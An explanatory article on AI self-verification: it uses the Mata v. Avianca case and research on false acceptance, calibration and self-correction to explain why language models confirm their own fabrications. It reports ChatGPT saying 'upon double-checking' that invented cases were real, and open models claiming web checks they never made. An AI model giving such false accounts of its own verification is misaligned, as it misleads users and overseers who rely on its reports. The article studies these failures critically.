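# Why language models confirm their own fabrications when asked to check them

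## What happens when a model is asked to check something it made up?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on these models. They sometimes cite a court decision, book or person that does not exist, complete with name, date and page number. People usually call this "hallucination", but they also use that word for other kinds of error. *Fabrication* is a narrower term for a specific detail, source or entity that a model states as fact but that is false or does not exist. The simplest remedy is to ask the model whether the thing is real. This is *self-verification*, in which a model judges whether its own earlier statement is true, and the model often confirms the fabrication.

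A New York lawsuit, *Mata v. Avianca*, made the problem public in 2023. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury, and Avianca argued that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to look for precedents. The brief his firm filed on 1 March 2023 cited several decisions that ChatGPT had made up, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a 2019 ruling by the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit.

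Schwartz later gave the court screenshots in which he questions ChatGPT about these cases. Maruf (2023) reported the exchange for CNN in *Lawyer apologizes for fake court citations from ChatGPT*, and Mind Matters' *Lawyer Hammered for Using ChatGPT* (2023) quotes it most fully. Schwartz first typed "Is varghese a real case". ChatGPT answered that it was and repeated the full citation. When he asked "What is your source", ChatGPT apologised for "the confusion earlier" and said that, "upon double-checking", the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two big commercial databases of American law. Finally, he asked whether the other cases were fake. ChatGPT answered that they were also real and could be found in the same databases.

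Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) found that all of this was false. The clerk of the Eleventh Circuit confirmed that the ruling was not authentic and that no party called Varghese had appeared there since electronic filing began in 2010. The docket number belonged to another case, and the page citation led to the middle of a decision by a different court. ChatGPT had invented five other decisions in the filings.

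On 22 June 2023 Castel imposed a single $5,000 penalty jointly on Schwartz, his colleague Peter LoDuca and their firm. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge whose name ChatGPT had put on a fake opinion. He found bad faith because the lawyers stood by the opinions after their opponent and the court had questioned them, and because they misled the court about what they had done. He did not penalize them for using the software, and saw "nothing inherently improper about using a reliable artificial intelligence tool".

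It is still unclear when Schwartz asked his questions. In May, he swore in *Affidavit* (Schwartz, 2023) that ChatGPT had "assured the reliability" of its content, which suggested that he had asked before filing and trusted the reply. In June he declared that he had asked only after the judge's order of 4 May, when he already suspected the truth. Castel called the two accounts contradictory. The exchange is therefore poor evidence that a false confirmation caused the filing, but it is still good evidence that ChatGPT gave one, whatever Schwartz was thinking when he asked.

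The fake *Varghese* opinion also mixes invented and real material. Some of the decisions it cites are *nonexistent entities*, which have plausible names but don't exist. *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* is a real Supreme Court case, but the opinion gives it the citation of a different case from an appeals court. *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng* is real and correctly cited, but the words quoted from it are false. Asking the model whether each case exists would at best expose the invented decisions, and even a correct answer about *Tseng* would leave the false quotation undetected.

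### What the model works from

*The ChatGPT Lawyer Explains Himself* (Weiser and Schweber, 2023) reports that Schwartz told the court at the hearing he had taken ChatGPT for "a super search engine". His questions would have made sense if it were one, because a search engine that has found a document can go back and look at it. But the ChatGPT he used had no connection to any legal database, which was the central point of Lyon's (2023) explanation to other lawyers in *Fake Cases Real Consequences Misuse of ChatGPT*. It had learned what a citation looks like and could produce more text in the same form.

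A chat model handles text as *tokens*, each a short word or a piece of a longer one. To write a reply, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software running the model picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and repeats this with the longer text until the reply is complete.

Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters and its *context*. The parameters are the billions of numbers that training adjusted, and they store whatever the model has kept from its training text in a compressed, lossy form. This is what people mean by a model's memory. The context is all the text the model is given at that moment, including the developer's instructions, the user's messages, any documents the user has pasted in, and the model's own earlier replies.

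When Schwartz asked ChatGPT for a source, the conversation already contained a *Varghese* citation and a statement that the case was real. A chat transcript marks who wrote each message, but not which statements have solid support in the training text and which the model made up. So the model continues a conversation in which *Varghese* is an established fact. Without a search, it has nothing to check the case against except the same parameters that produced it.

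In *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) picked out the phrase "upon double-checking" as the worst part of the exchange, because ChatGPT had no way to double-check anything. He suggested that a chatbot produces the most likely continuation of a conversation, and that people who are asked whether they are sure very often reply that they have checked. This was a guess about the training data, and he did not test it. It fits the wording well but does not explain why ChatGPT confirmed its answer instead of retracting it with embarrassment, which people also commonly do.

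Many chatbots can now run a web search, which adds the results to the context. The model can then check its answer against an outside source, which can succeed where self-verification fails. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This gives them more opportunity to produce a fact that conflicts with their first answer, but unless they call a tool, they still draw on the same parameters and context as before.

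The mechanism does not guarantee a false "yes". On 27 May 2023 Willison asked ChatGPT 3.5 for a complete summary of *Varghese*. Sometimes it produced a realistic fake, and at other times it apologised that it could find no information on the case. He gave no counts, and noted that the software might have changed since Schwartz used it. Still, the same prompt led to opposite results, as one would expect of a program that picks its tokens partly at random. A single transcript such as Schwartz's therefore shows that a false confirmation can happen, but gives almost no evidence of how often.

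### Verdict, revision, fresh answer

People use "check your answer" for at least three different requests, and results for one of them do not carry over to the others.

A user can ask the model for a verdict on its earlier answer, as Schwartz did when he asked whether a case was real. The model then judges the answer without changing it. To score the verdict, a researcher needs to know independently whether the answer was true.

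Revision is different because it changes the answer. If Schwartz had told ChatGPT to correct any mistakes in its list of cases, he would have received a new list. ChatGPT might have removed *Varghese*, replaced it with another invented case, or dropped a real one. A test of revision should measure whether the new list is more accurate than the old one. Researchers call revision without search, tools, a second model or any hint of a mistake *intrinsic self-correction*, and their experiments on whether it helps have given mixed results.

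The user can also ask the question again in a *fresh context*, a new conversation in which the model cannot see its earlier answer or the exchange that led to it. Schwartz could have opened a new chat, asked again for decisions on bankruptcy and the time limit, and checked whether *Varghese* came back. The user, not the model, compares the answers, and the comparison measures consistency. If the case does not come back, that is a weak warning sign, since a model may list different real cases each time. If it does, the model may know the case, or it may have a stable tendency to invent it.

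Schwartz made one other request that felt like verification, and it did more harm than his three questions. When the court demanded copies of the decisions, he asked ChatGPT for the opinions, and it wrote excerpts of them. This is elaboration, in which the model adds detail as if the case existed, and a trusting reader sees each detail as further proof. Schwartz testified that he never thought the cases could be made up.

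The added detail did contain flaws that a sceptical reader could find. Castel noticed that the *Varghese* opinion begins as a woman's claim for wrongful death and then describes the claims of a man who had been refused a seat on a flight from Bangkok. Another fake, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cites itself as precedent. But Castel, not the model, drew the conclusion from these flaws, and he had court records to confirm it. Schwartz had also made a real check, which gave the right answer. He admitted at the hearing that he had once looked up the *Varghese* citation and failed to find the case.

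### How much a "yes" is worth

Measuring how well a model checks its own statements takes two numbers, because the model can make two kinds of error. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of its false statements that it calls true. The *false rejection rate* is the share of its true statements that it calls false. ChatGPT's "yes" to *Varghese* was a false acceptance. Schwartz had confirmed two of the cited decisions in Fastcase, the research service his firm paid for. If ChatGPT had called one of those fake, that would have been a false rejection.

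A model is a better checker the more often it accepts real details than invented ones. Measuring this requires both the false rejection rate and the share of fabrications caught. A model that answers "yes" to everything has a false rejection rate of zero, and one that answers "no" to everything catches every fabrication, but both are useless as checkers.

Suppose a model checks 100 details from its own answers, of which 60 are real and 40 are invented. It accepts 90% of the real details, so its false rejection rate is 10%. It also accepts 70% of the invented ones, which is its false acceptance rate.

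| | Verdict "real" | Verdict "not real" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real details | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Invented details | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| Total | 82 | 18 | 100 |

Before the check, a detail picked at random had a 60% chance of being real. After a "yes", the chance is 54 out of 82, or about 66%. The gain is only six percentage points, even though the checker recognises nine in ten real details, because it also confirms many invented ones.

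The general formula shows where the gain comes from. Let *p* be the share of details that are real, *a* the rate at which the model accepts real ones, and *f* the false acceptance rate. The share of all details that receive a "yes" is

*y* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*f*

and the chance that a detail is real, given a "yes", is *pa* / *y*. Subtract the starting chance *p*, and the improvement comes to

*p*(1 − *p*)(*a* − *f*) / *y*.

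How much a "yes" raises the chance that a detail is real depends on the difference *a* − *f*. In the example, the difference is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, and the chance rises by 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 / 0.82, or about 0.06. If the model accepted inventions as readily as real details, the difference would be zero and a "yes" would carry no information, however confident it sounded. If the model still accepted 90% of real details but only 10% of inventions, a "yes" would raise the chance from 60% to 93%.

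A "no" from the same model is more informative than a "yes". Of the 18 details it rejects, 12 are inventions, so a rejection raises the chance that a detail is invented from 40% to 67%. This is typical of a checker strongly biased towards "yes", and its rare objections deserve attention. They are not proof, however, because the other six rejected details are real.

The starting share also matters, and users seldom know it. Castel had ordered copies of nine decisions cited in the brief. Six were entirely invented and a seventh, *Zicherman*, did not exist as cited, so only two of the nine, or 22%, were real. Nobody measured the error rates of the ChatGPT version Schwartz used, but if they had matched those of the model in the example, a "yes" would have raised the probability that any one of these decisions was real from 22% to 27%.

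Asking again does not add much. If two checks by the model in the example were independent, two "yes" verdicts would raise the chance from 60% to about 71%. But when both questions are asked in the same conversation, the same parameters produce the second answer, with the first "yes" now part of the context. If the second "yes" merely follows from the first, the chance stays at the 66% it reached after the first, and a third adds nothing either.

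## How often do models accept their own false answers?

The 70% false acceptance rate in that example is made up. Measured rates range from about 3%, for claims that a model could check against a list in its prompt, to an average of 71%, for small models judging their own readings of medical images. Most of this evidence concerns false statements about real things. The main test on invented items used book and article titles. It measured how well a model's verdicts separate real titles from fake ones, rather than a false acceptance rate.

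### Claims made in defence of a wrong answer

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested whether ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) and GPT-4 could recognise false claims they had made to support a wrong answer. They wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions. One set asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime, and every number was. Another asked whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and none had. Each question in the last set listed twelve one-way flights among fourteen cities and asked whether any series of flights led from one city to another, and none did.

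Because every question in a set had the same right answer, any justification of a wrong answer had to include something false, such as a made-up factor, senator or flight. For instance, GPT-4 denied that 9,677 is prime and claimed that 13 × 745 = 9,677, when the product is 9,685. Both models opened with "Yes" or "No" in more than 95% of their replies, before giving any reasons. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model can't work out the answer to a question about primes or flight routes in the computation that produces a single token, so the opening word is often wrong, and the model then writes an explanation consistent with it, which they call snowballing.

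To test the explanations, the researchers first isolated the false claims. They picked out the flights by hand and used ChatGPT to extract the factors and the senators' names, and found no mistakes in the 30 extractions they checked for each. Then they opened a new session and asked the same model about each claim alone, such as whether a number is divisible by 13, whether a senator attended a certain college, or whether there is a flight from city K to city G. For the flight questions, they gave the model the list of flights again.

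| Task | Model | False claims | Recognised as wrong | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | ChatGPT | 410 | 396 | 3.4% |
| Flights | GPT-4 | 442 | 417 | 5.7% |
| Factors | ChatGPT | 339 | 125 | 63.1% |
| Factors | GPT-4 | 374 | 346 | 7.5% |
| Senators | ChatGPT | 153 | 98 | 35.9% |
| Senators | GPT-4 | 435 | 323 | 25.7% |

The paper reports that ChatGPT recognised 67% of its mistakes and GPT-4 87%, averaged over the three tasks. One of the figures for ChatGPT on the senator task must be wrong, because the paper gives 98 out of 153 as 68.6% when it is actually 64.1%. If the count is right, ChatGPT's average drops to 66%.

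Checking a flight doesn't require memory, because the list of flights is in the prompt and the model only has to look for a line from city K to city G. Checking a factor doesn't require a stored fact about the number either, because division works for any number. GPT-4 wrote that 10,733 is 3 × 3,577, but the digits of 10,733 add up to 14, which is not a multiple of three, so 3 can't be a factor.

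GPT-4 had named John P. Hale, a senator from New Hampshire, as a graduate of the University of Pennsylvania. When the researchers asked separately where he studied, it answered Bowdoin. That fact can't be calculated, so presumably GPT-4's training text contained his biography. When a model invents a person, it has no true record that could contradict the false one, and it can't find the answer in the prompt or work it out.

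Even for real people, the stored fact may be missing or too weak. GPT-4 had also claimed that Willis Smith, a real senator from North Carolina, went to Dartmouth College, which he never attended. In the new session it confirmed this and added another false detail, that he had graduated in 1917.

ChatGPT accepted nearly two thirds of its false factors, which shows that a model can accept a false claim even when the claim is easy to check. It had to answer the divisibility question with only "Yes" or "No", which left no room to write out the division. That may be why it did poorly, although GPT-4 did well on questions in the same form.

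Zhang and colleagues also don't report how often the models rejected true claims, which we would need to know to judge how well they check answers. The numbers were all prime, so a model that answered "No" to every question about a factor would have scored 100%. GPT-4 didn't reject everything, since it correctly confirmed that Hale had represented New Hampshire, but one example isn't enough to estimate a rate.

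Many of the false claims in this test had little to do with missing knowledge. When the researchers added "Let's think step by step" to the original questions, both models answered every senator question correctly, although GPT-4 had got 87% of them wrong before. On flights, ChatGPT's error rate fell from 82% to 28% and GPT-4's from 88% to 4%. GPT-4 still made 58 mistakes over the three tasks, and it recognised the false claim behind 55 of them. These results are encouraging for false claims that a model makes only because it answered too soon, but less so for a fabrication like *Varghese*, because no amount of reasoning would produce a real case.

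### References that do not exist

Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, came closer to Schwartz's question. They asked six models for five existing works on each of 200 computer science topics, which gave 1,000 titles per model. They counted a title as real if a Bing search for its exact words found anything. Four computer scientists labelled 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with Bing on at least 99. By the Bing test, GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles, ChatGPT 59.6%, the older GPT-3 73.6%, and three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 between 66% and 77%.

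The researchers then used three yes/no prompts to ask each model whether the titles it had generated existed. One prompt contained only the question. The other two added that a language model or an assistant had produced the reference, and one of these also listed other references for comparison. Each model answered each prompt ten times, with some randomness, and the title's score was the share of "yes" answers.

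The usual summary of such scores is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen real title scores higher than a randomly chosen invented one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. GPT-4 reached 0.887 with the plainest question. Asking it several times who wrote the work and comparing the answers worked about as well. For ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2, this second method did better than the yes/no prompts. Agrawal and colleagues found that none of their methods detected inventions effectively for GPT-3 and the two smaller Llama 2 models.

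So GPT-4's answers did contain information about which titles were fake, but a user who asks only once may not benefit from it. Suppose a model says "yes" ten times out of ten for every real title and seven times out of ten for every invented one. Its AUC is 1, because every real title gets more yeses than every fake. But a user who asks about each title once will still get a "yes" for about 70% of the fakes. To tell the two apart, the user would have to repeat the question and know that seven yeses out of ten suggests a fake.

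The yes/no prompts failed mainly on invented references that sounded plausible, such as surveys and book chapters. Titles of the form "A survey on X" are so common that one could probably exist for almost any topic. Many other invented titles combined parts of real ones. For example, "Privacy-Preserving Attribute-Based Access Control in Cloud Computing" looks like a blend of two real titles, one about grid computing and the other about access control in the cloud.

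The labels also have two weaknesses, which Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge. A title that Bing finds may not have been in a model's training text, and a near miss, such as a real title with one word missing, is hard to classify as real or invented. The study also used only computer science titles, which are easy to find online and probably common in training text, so a model may do worse on obscure court decisions.

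### The probability behind the verdict

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic measured the probability that models assigned to their own answers being true. The models had 800 million to 52 billion parameters, and most had been trained only to predict text, not to act as chatbots. A model first answered a question. The researchers then showed it the question again with its own answer as the "proposed answer", and asked whether this was (A) True or (B) False. They called the probability that the model gave to option A "P(True)". A chatbot user sees only the chosen word, and can't tell a P(True) of 51% from one of 99%.

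The questions included trivia, arithmetic, mathematical word problems, missing words in a passage and short Python programs. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be correct than the model's answers overall, and the gap was wider for larger models. In the earlier formula, *a* − *f* was clearly above zero, so a verdict of "true" was evidence that the answer was correct.

A model is *calibrated* if the probabilities it gives match how often its answers are correct, so that, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives a 70% probability are correct. Without examples in the prompt, the models separated right answers from wrong ones but were badly calibrated, and P(True) for a typical answer was near 50%. Calibration became reasonable when the prompt contained 20 solved examples of the same kind of task.

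Kadavath and colleagues also had the model answer each question five times, then showed it all five answers before asking it to judge one of them. In their example, the model must judge whether James Monroe was the third president of the United States, after seeing two answers of Thomas Jefferson and one each of Monroe, John Adams and George Washington. Seeing the other answers improved the model's judgments on all the short-answer tasks, but helped less with programs and word problems. The list probably helps by showing when the model was guessing. In their separate test on trivia, repeated answers varied less on questions the model got right.

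These results are the most favourable of the early measurements, but several things limit what they mean for chatbots. The researchers found it harder for a model to judge its own answers than those of smaller models. They also warned that the further training used to make a chatbot would worsen calibration. In a short experiment with such a model, they mostly repaired the damage by flattening its probabilities, which someone using a chat window can't do. Trivia questions also have real answers, so a wrong answer is usually a real person or place that the model may have information about.

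*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) ran a similar test on small open models. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the average gap between a model's probability and its accuracy ranged from 6 percentage points for Phi-2 to 34 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B. The probabilities from DeepSeek, the newer and larger of the two, were therefore a much worse guide to whether its answers were correct. Rewording the prompt changed each model's gap by less than two points.

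### Rates for newer models

The clearest recent false acceptance rate comes from medicine. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six small open-weight (publicly downloadable) models that read both images and text, including Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma-4-E4B and MedGemma-1.5-4B. Each model answered questions about medical images from five datasets. It then saw the image, the question and its own answer in a fresh context, and judged whether the answer was correct.

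On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. False acceptance was more common than false rejection in 27 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset. The models' verdicts were wrong 48.5% of the time, barely better than chance, so a single "correct" verdict is weak evidence that an answer is right.

To test whether seeing the proposed answer was swaying the models, Jin and colleagues had each model answer the question again without seeing its first attempt. When the first answer was wrong, the model made the same or a compatible error 79.0% of the time. They also replaced the image with a very similar one from the same dataset. The models still accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers they had accepted before, and a slightly larger share of the correct ones. Some pairs of images would presumably call for the same answer, but the result still suggests that many verdicts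 did not depend on details of the image shown.

Medical images are very different from invented court cases, and these models are much smaller than the ones behind the leading chatbots. There is no known comparable rate for 2026 frontier models checking people, books or cases they invented themselves, and the closest evidence measures something else.

Some of the research measures how often models fabricate information, not whether they accept it when asked to check. For *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) collected 69,557 citations from ten commercial models and checked them against three scholarly databases. The share of fabricated citations ranged from 11.4% to 56.8%, depending on the model. The best of these models did much better than GPT-4 in 2023, but they still leave users with many fabricated citations to catch. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests whether models such as GPT-5.1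 and Claude can label citations as valid, hallucinated or uncertain. But the citations come from a benchmark, so the results show how well models check references in general, not how well they catch their own fabrications.

In other studies, models state their confidence along with each answer. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), models from six laboratories, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They gave a rating of 80 or higher for 120 of 167 wrong answers (72%). The share falls to about half under an alternative scoring that counts fewer answers as wrong. No model declined to answer a question, though the scoring gave no credit for declining. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found that models usually gave lower confidence when they were wrong, but that their confidence often stayed high. In one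 DeepSeek setting, average confidence was nearly the same for right and wrong answers.

A model might give a wrong answer with 90% confidence and still reject it when asked again, roughly as GPT-4 did with its false factors in 2023. Stated confidence therefore doesn't show whether a model will accept its answer when checking it, but the figures do show that users can't rely on the newer models to signal doubt before the check begins.

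A model's claim that it checked its answer cannot replace a measurement. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) observed that many open-weight models occasionally wrote that they had checked their answers on the web. ChatGPT's "upon double-checking" in the Schwartz exchange was the same kind of claim.

### Lawyers who left the checking to AI

No known court record since *Mata v. Avianca* quotes a chatbot confirming that a case it had invented was real, but courts have dealt with lawyers who used AI to check or repair AI-assisted work.

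*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a lawyer who used Claude to write a motion in a personal injury case in Louisiana. His law clerk found fabricated quotes in the first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct the errors and filed the result without reading it through. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. found seven quotes that were missing from the cited decisions or misrepresented them. On 18 May 2026 he fined the lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course. The lawyer had asked Claude to revise the draft rather than judge whether it was accurate. The motion still contained errors even though he had told Claude that something was wrong.

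Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York trademark case in which a lawyer put his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. Fourteen of the 60 cases in the brief did not exist. He then submitted more false citations, including one in his reply to the court's order to explain the earlier ones. In February 2026 Judge Failla entered a default judgment, so the lawyer's client lost the case. The lawyer said he had found his cases through an internet search before the reviews began. If so, the AI may have added some of the false citations during the review, which would be a different failure from approving fakes that were already there.

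Many lawyers in such cases did no checking at all. The National Law Review's *Don’t Let Your Lawyer’s AI Problem Become Yours* describes *In re Richburg*, in which a lawyer with forty years' experience asked Microsoft's Copilot for supporting cases and put them straight into a motion. The Straits Times reports that the French lawyer Damien Charlotin has collected 1,600 court documents with AI errors from 35 countries, 1,116 of them from the United States. We can't use his collection to estimate how often a chatbot's check fails, because it leaves out the fakes that lawyers caught in time.

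Models catch more false citations when they can look up the actual court decisions, but they still miss some. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) gave models search tools and had them look for false citations, some of them planted, in legal text. GPT-5 found more than 80% of the misquotations and misrepresented rulings, the kind of error that Edwards found in Louisiana, while weaker models found around half.

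### Why the rates differ

The same model can accept its own false answers at very different rates depending on the type of claim. Under the same procedure, GPT-4 accepted 6% of its false claims about flights and 26% of its false claims about senators. Jin and colleagues compared five of their models on medical and everyday images and found that false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on the medical ones.

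The acceptance rate also depends on the model. Zhang and colleagues used the same wording to ask ChatGPT and GPT-4 about the false factors that each had produced, and ChatGPT accepted its own at about eight times GPT-4's rate.

The effect of wording depends on the model. In the test on references, GPT-4 did best when asked simply whether a title existed. The two smaller Llama 2 models did best when told where the reference had come from, though they remained poor checkers. Small changes in phrasing may matter less than the prompt's content, since Kadavath and colleagues got much better calibration by adding solved examples.

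Context is the hardest factor to judge from these experiments. Zhang and colleagues and Jin and colleagues both asked the model about the claim in a new session, and their rates still ranged from 3% to 71%, so a fresh context does not guarantee a good check. Schwartz asked his questions in a conversation where ChatGPT had already presented *Varghese* as real, and neither team measured that situation. The two studies also used different models, claims and questions, so the published figures don't show how much each difference contributed to the gap in rates.

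## Does asking a model to check and revise make its answers better?

Many users want a model to improve its answer, not just judge it. The Louisiana lawyer, for example, told Claude to correct the errors in his motion. In 2023 this seemed likely to work, because spotting a mistake is often easier than avoiding one, and the first experiments reported large gains.

### A loop of feedback and revision

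Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, had a model write an answer, write feedback on it, and then write a new version with the feedback in its context. The same model did every step, and the loop ran up to four times. In one example, the model wrote a program that added the numbers from 1 to N one by one. It then wrote feedback that a formula would be faster, and used the formula in the second version. Across seven tasks, GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 improved by about 20 percentage points on average.

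Most of these tasks rewarded something a reader can see in the text, such as a more engaging reply or a more readable program. Judges preferred GPT-4's revised dialogue replies to its originals in 74.6% of comparisons, but a more engaging reply isn't necessarily more accurate. On school mathematics, where each problem has one right answer, no model gained more than 0.2 points. ChatGPT's feedback there was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. It got about a quarter of the problems wrong, so even if all its other comments were about wrong answers, it approved roughly three quarters of its mistakes. Madaan and colleagues got mathematics gains of more than five points only when an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong.

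Reflexion, a method that Noah Shinn and colleagues introduced in the same year, used outside signals of this kind. The model attempts a task, reflects on what went wrong and tries again. In games and programming, the signal came from the game or from running the code. In their survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the signal came from comparing the model's answer with the correct one. A user who asks a question because they don't know the answer can't make that comparison.

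### Without the answer key

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested self-correction without telling the model whether its answers were right. They used three sets of questions on which earlier studies had reported gains: school mathematics problems from GSM8K, common-sense questions with five options each from CommonSenseQA, and 100 questions from HotpotQA, which the models had to answer from memory.

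The model answered the question, reviewed its answer for problems, and then answered again based on that review. It could review and revise up to twice. The researchers first used the answer key to stop the process as soon as an answer was correct. They then ran it without the key, so the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

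| Test | Model | First answer | With the key | No key, one round | No key, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GSM8K | GPT-4 | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| CommonSenseQA | GPT-3.5 | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| CommonSenseQA | GPT-4 | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-3.5 | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4 | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

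With the key, accuracy can't fall, because the model never revises a correct answer. Accuracy can also rise through guessing alone. On a question with five options, a model that guessed at random among the options it had not yet tried would fix half of its wrong answers in two rounds. That would take GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9% on CommonSenseQA, close to the 89.7% it reached by reviewing its answers.

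Without the answer key, every model lost accuracy after two rounds of checking and revising. GPT-4-Turbo lost about one percentage point on both mathematics and common sense. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 fell from 62% to 36.5% on mathematics and from 64% to 36.5% on common sense.

Of the three tests, HotpotQA is the most like asking about a book or a court case, because the model has to remember the facts. On the 100 questions used, GPT-3.5 got one fewer right after revising, and GPT-4 got six fewer. These results don't show that revision helps with remembered facts, but the sample is too small to show that it hurts.

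*Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (Zhou, Tao and colleagues, 2024) reports similar losses on other tasks. When GPT-3.5 had three correctly worked examples in its prompt, self-correction cut its accuracy on base-9 addition from 46.4% to 24.3%, and on working out family relationships from 45.7% to 21.8%. Self-correction also lowered its accuracy on the other three tasks. When the worked examples contained errors, self-correction helped a little on base-9 addition but still lowered average accuracy on all the other tasks.

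### Better first prompts and equal numbers of answers

Some of the early gains came from a weak first prompt. One of the tasks in *Self-Refine* was to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, and revision raised ChatGPT's coverage of the concepts from 44% to 67%. Huang and colleagues noticed that the requirement to include every concept wasn't clearly stated until the feedback stage. When they added it to the first prompt, ChatGPT covered 81.8% of the concepts before any revision, and revision then lowered this to 75.1%. A user who knows what a good answer must contain should therefore state it in the first prompt.

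Another problem is that revision uses extra computation, which could be used in other ways. Two rounds of review and revision take five calls to the model, including the first answer. In *self-consistency*, the model instead answers the same question several times from scratch, and the most common answer is chosen. Huang and colleagues compared this with a debate in which three copies of ChatGPT read and criticised one another's answers. On GSM8K, a single answer was right 76.7% of the time. The debate reached 83.0% with nine responses in all, but a vote among nine separate answers reached 88.2% without any criticism.

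### Why a good checker can still lower accuracy

Revision changes accuracy in two ways, by turning wrong answers into right ones and right answers into wrong ones. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right. The *fix rate* is the share of wrong answers that become right, and the *break rate* is the share of right answers that become wrong. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × fix rate − *a* × break rate.

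Suppose a model gives 400 answers, of which 300 are right and 100 are wrong. If revision fixes 10% of the wrong answers and breaks 5% of the right ones, it fixes 10 answers and breaks 15. Accuracy falls from 75% to 73.75%, even though the fix rate is twice the break rate.

For revision to break even, the fix rate (the share of wrong answers corrected) has to be *a* / (1 − *a*) times the break rate (the share of right answers made wrong), where *a* is the model's accuracy before revision. The required ratio rises with accuracy, from three at 75% to more than 21 at GPT-4's 95.5% on GSM8K.

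Huang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 kept 74.7% of its GSM8K answers after two rounds of checking and revising. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to fix a wrong one. It changed its answers more often on CommonSenseQA, which the researchers attribute to wrong options that are somewhat relevant to the question.

*Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a model replacing a correct answer with a wrong one. Asked where you can find a snake in tall grass, GPT-3.5 correctly chose a field over a tropical forest. When the next prompt told it to find problems with this answer, it wrote that snakes also live in forests. In the last step, it changed its answer to the tropical forest.

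They also reran the prompts from Huang's study and counted the changes. GPT-3.5 first got 927 of 1,221 CommonSenseQA questions right. When asked to revise, it changed 149 of those correct answers (16%) to wrong ones and corrected 32 of the 294 wrong answers (11%). Accuracy fell from 75.9% to 66.3%.

In the same counts, GPT-3.5 was more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. It changed 26% of its wrong answers, including 43 that it replaced with other wrong answers, and 16% of its right ones. The review still lowered its accuracy because it started with about three times as many right answers as wrong ones, and every change to a right answer made it wrong, while less than half of the changes to wrong answers corrected them.

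The fall of about ten points is much smaller than the 38 points that Huang and colleagues measured after one round. Randomness in the replies doesn't seem to explain the gap, because accuracy fell by only about nine points when Liu and colleagues used the original study's randomness setting. They list a later version of GPT-3.5 in their set-up, which may explain the smaller fall. If so, the damage from revision can vary a lot between versions of the same model.

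### Neutral prompts

Liu and colleagues ran these tests to argue against Huang's conclusion. They thought that telling a model to find problems encourages it to change its answer whether or not anything is wrong. Their more neutral prompt asked the model to verify whether its response was the most appropriate answer and then answer again. They also set the *temperature*, which controls how randomly the software picks each token, to zero, so that it picks the most probable one.

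Under these conditions, GPT-3.5 changed 11 right answers to wrong ones on CommonSenseQA and corrected 12 wrong ones, a net gain of one question in 1,221. Across six tests, the average gain was 1.1 points for GPT-3.5, 0.6 for GPT-4, 0.9 for Mistral 7B and 1.0 for Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers report that all four average gains are statistically significant. GPT-3.5 gained much more on HotpotQA, going from 31% to 47%, but that prompt included passages the model could reread, as GPT-4 could reread the list of flights in the snowballing experiment.

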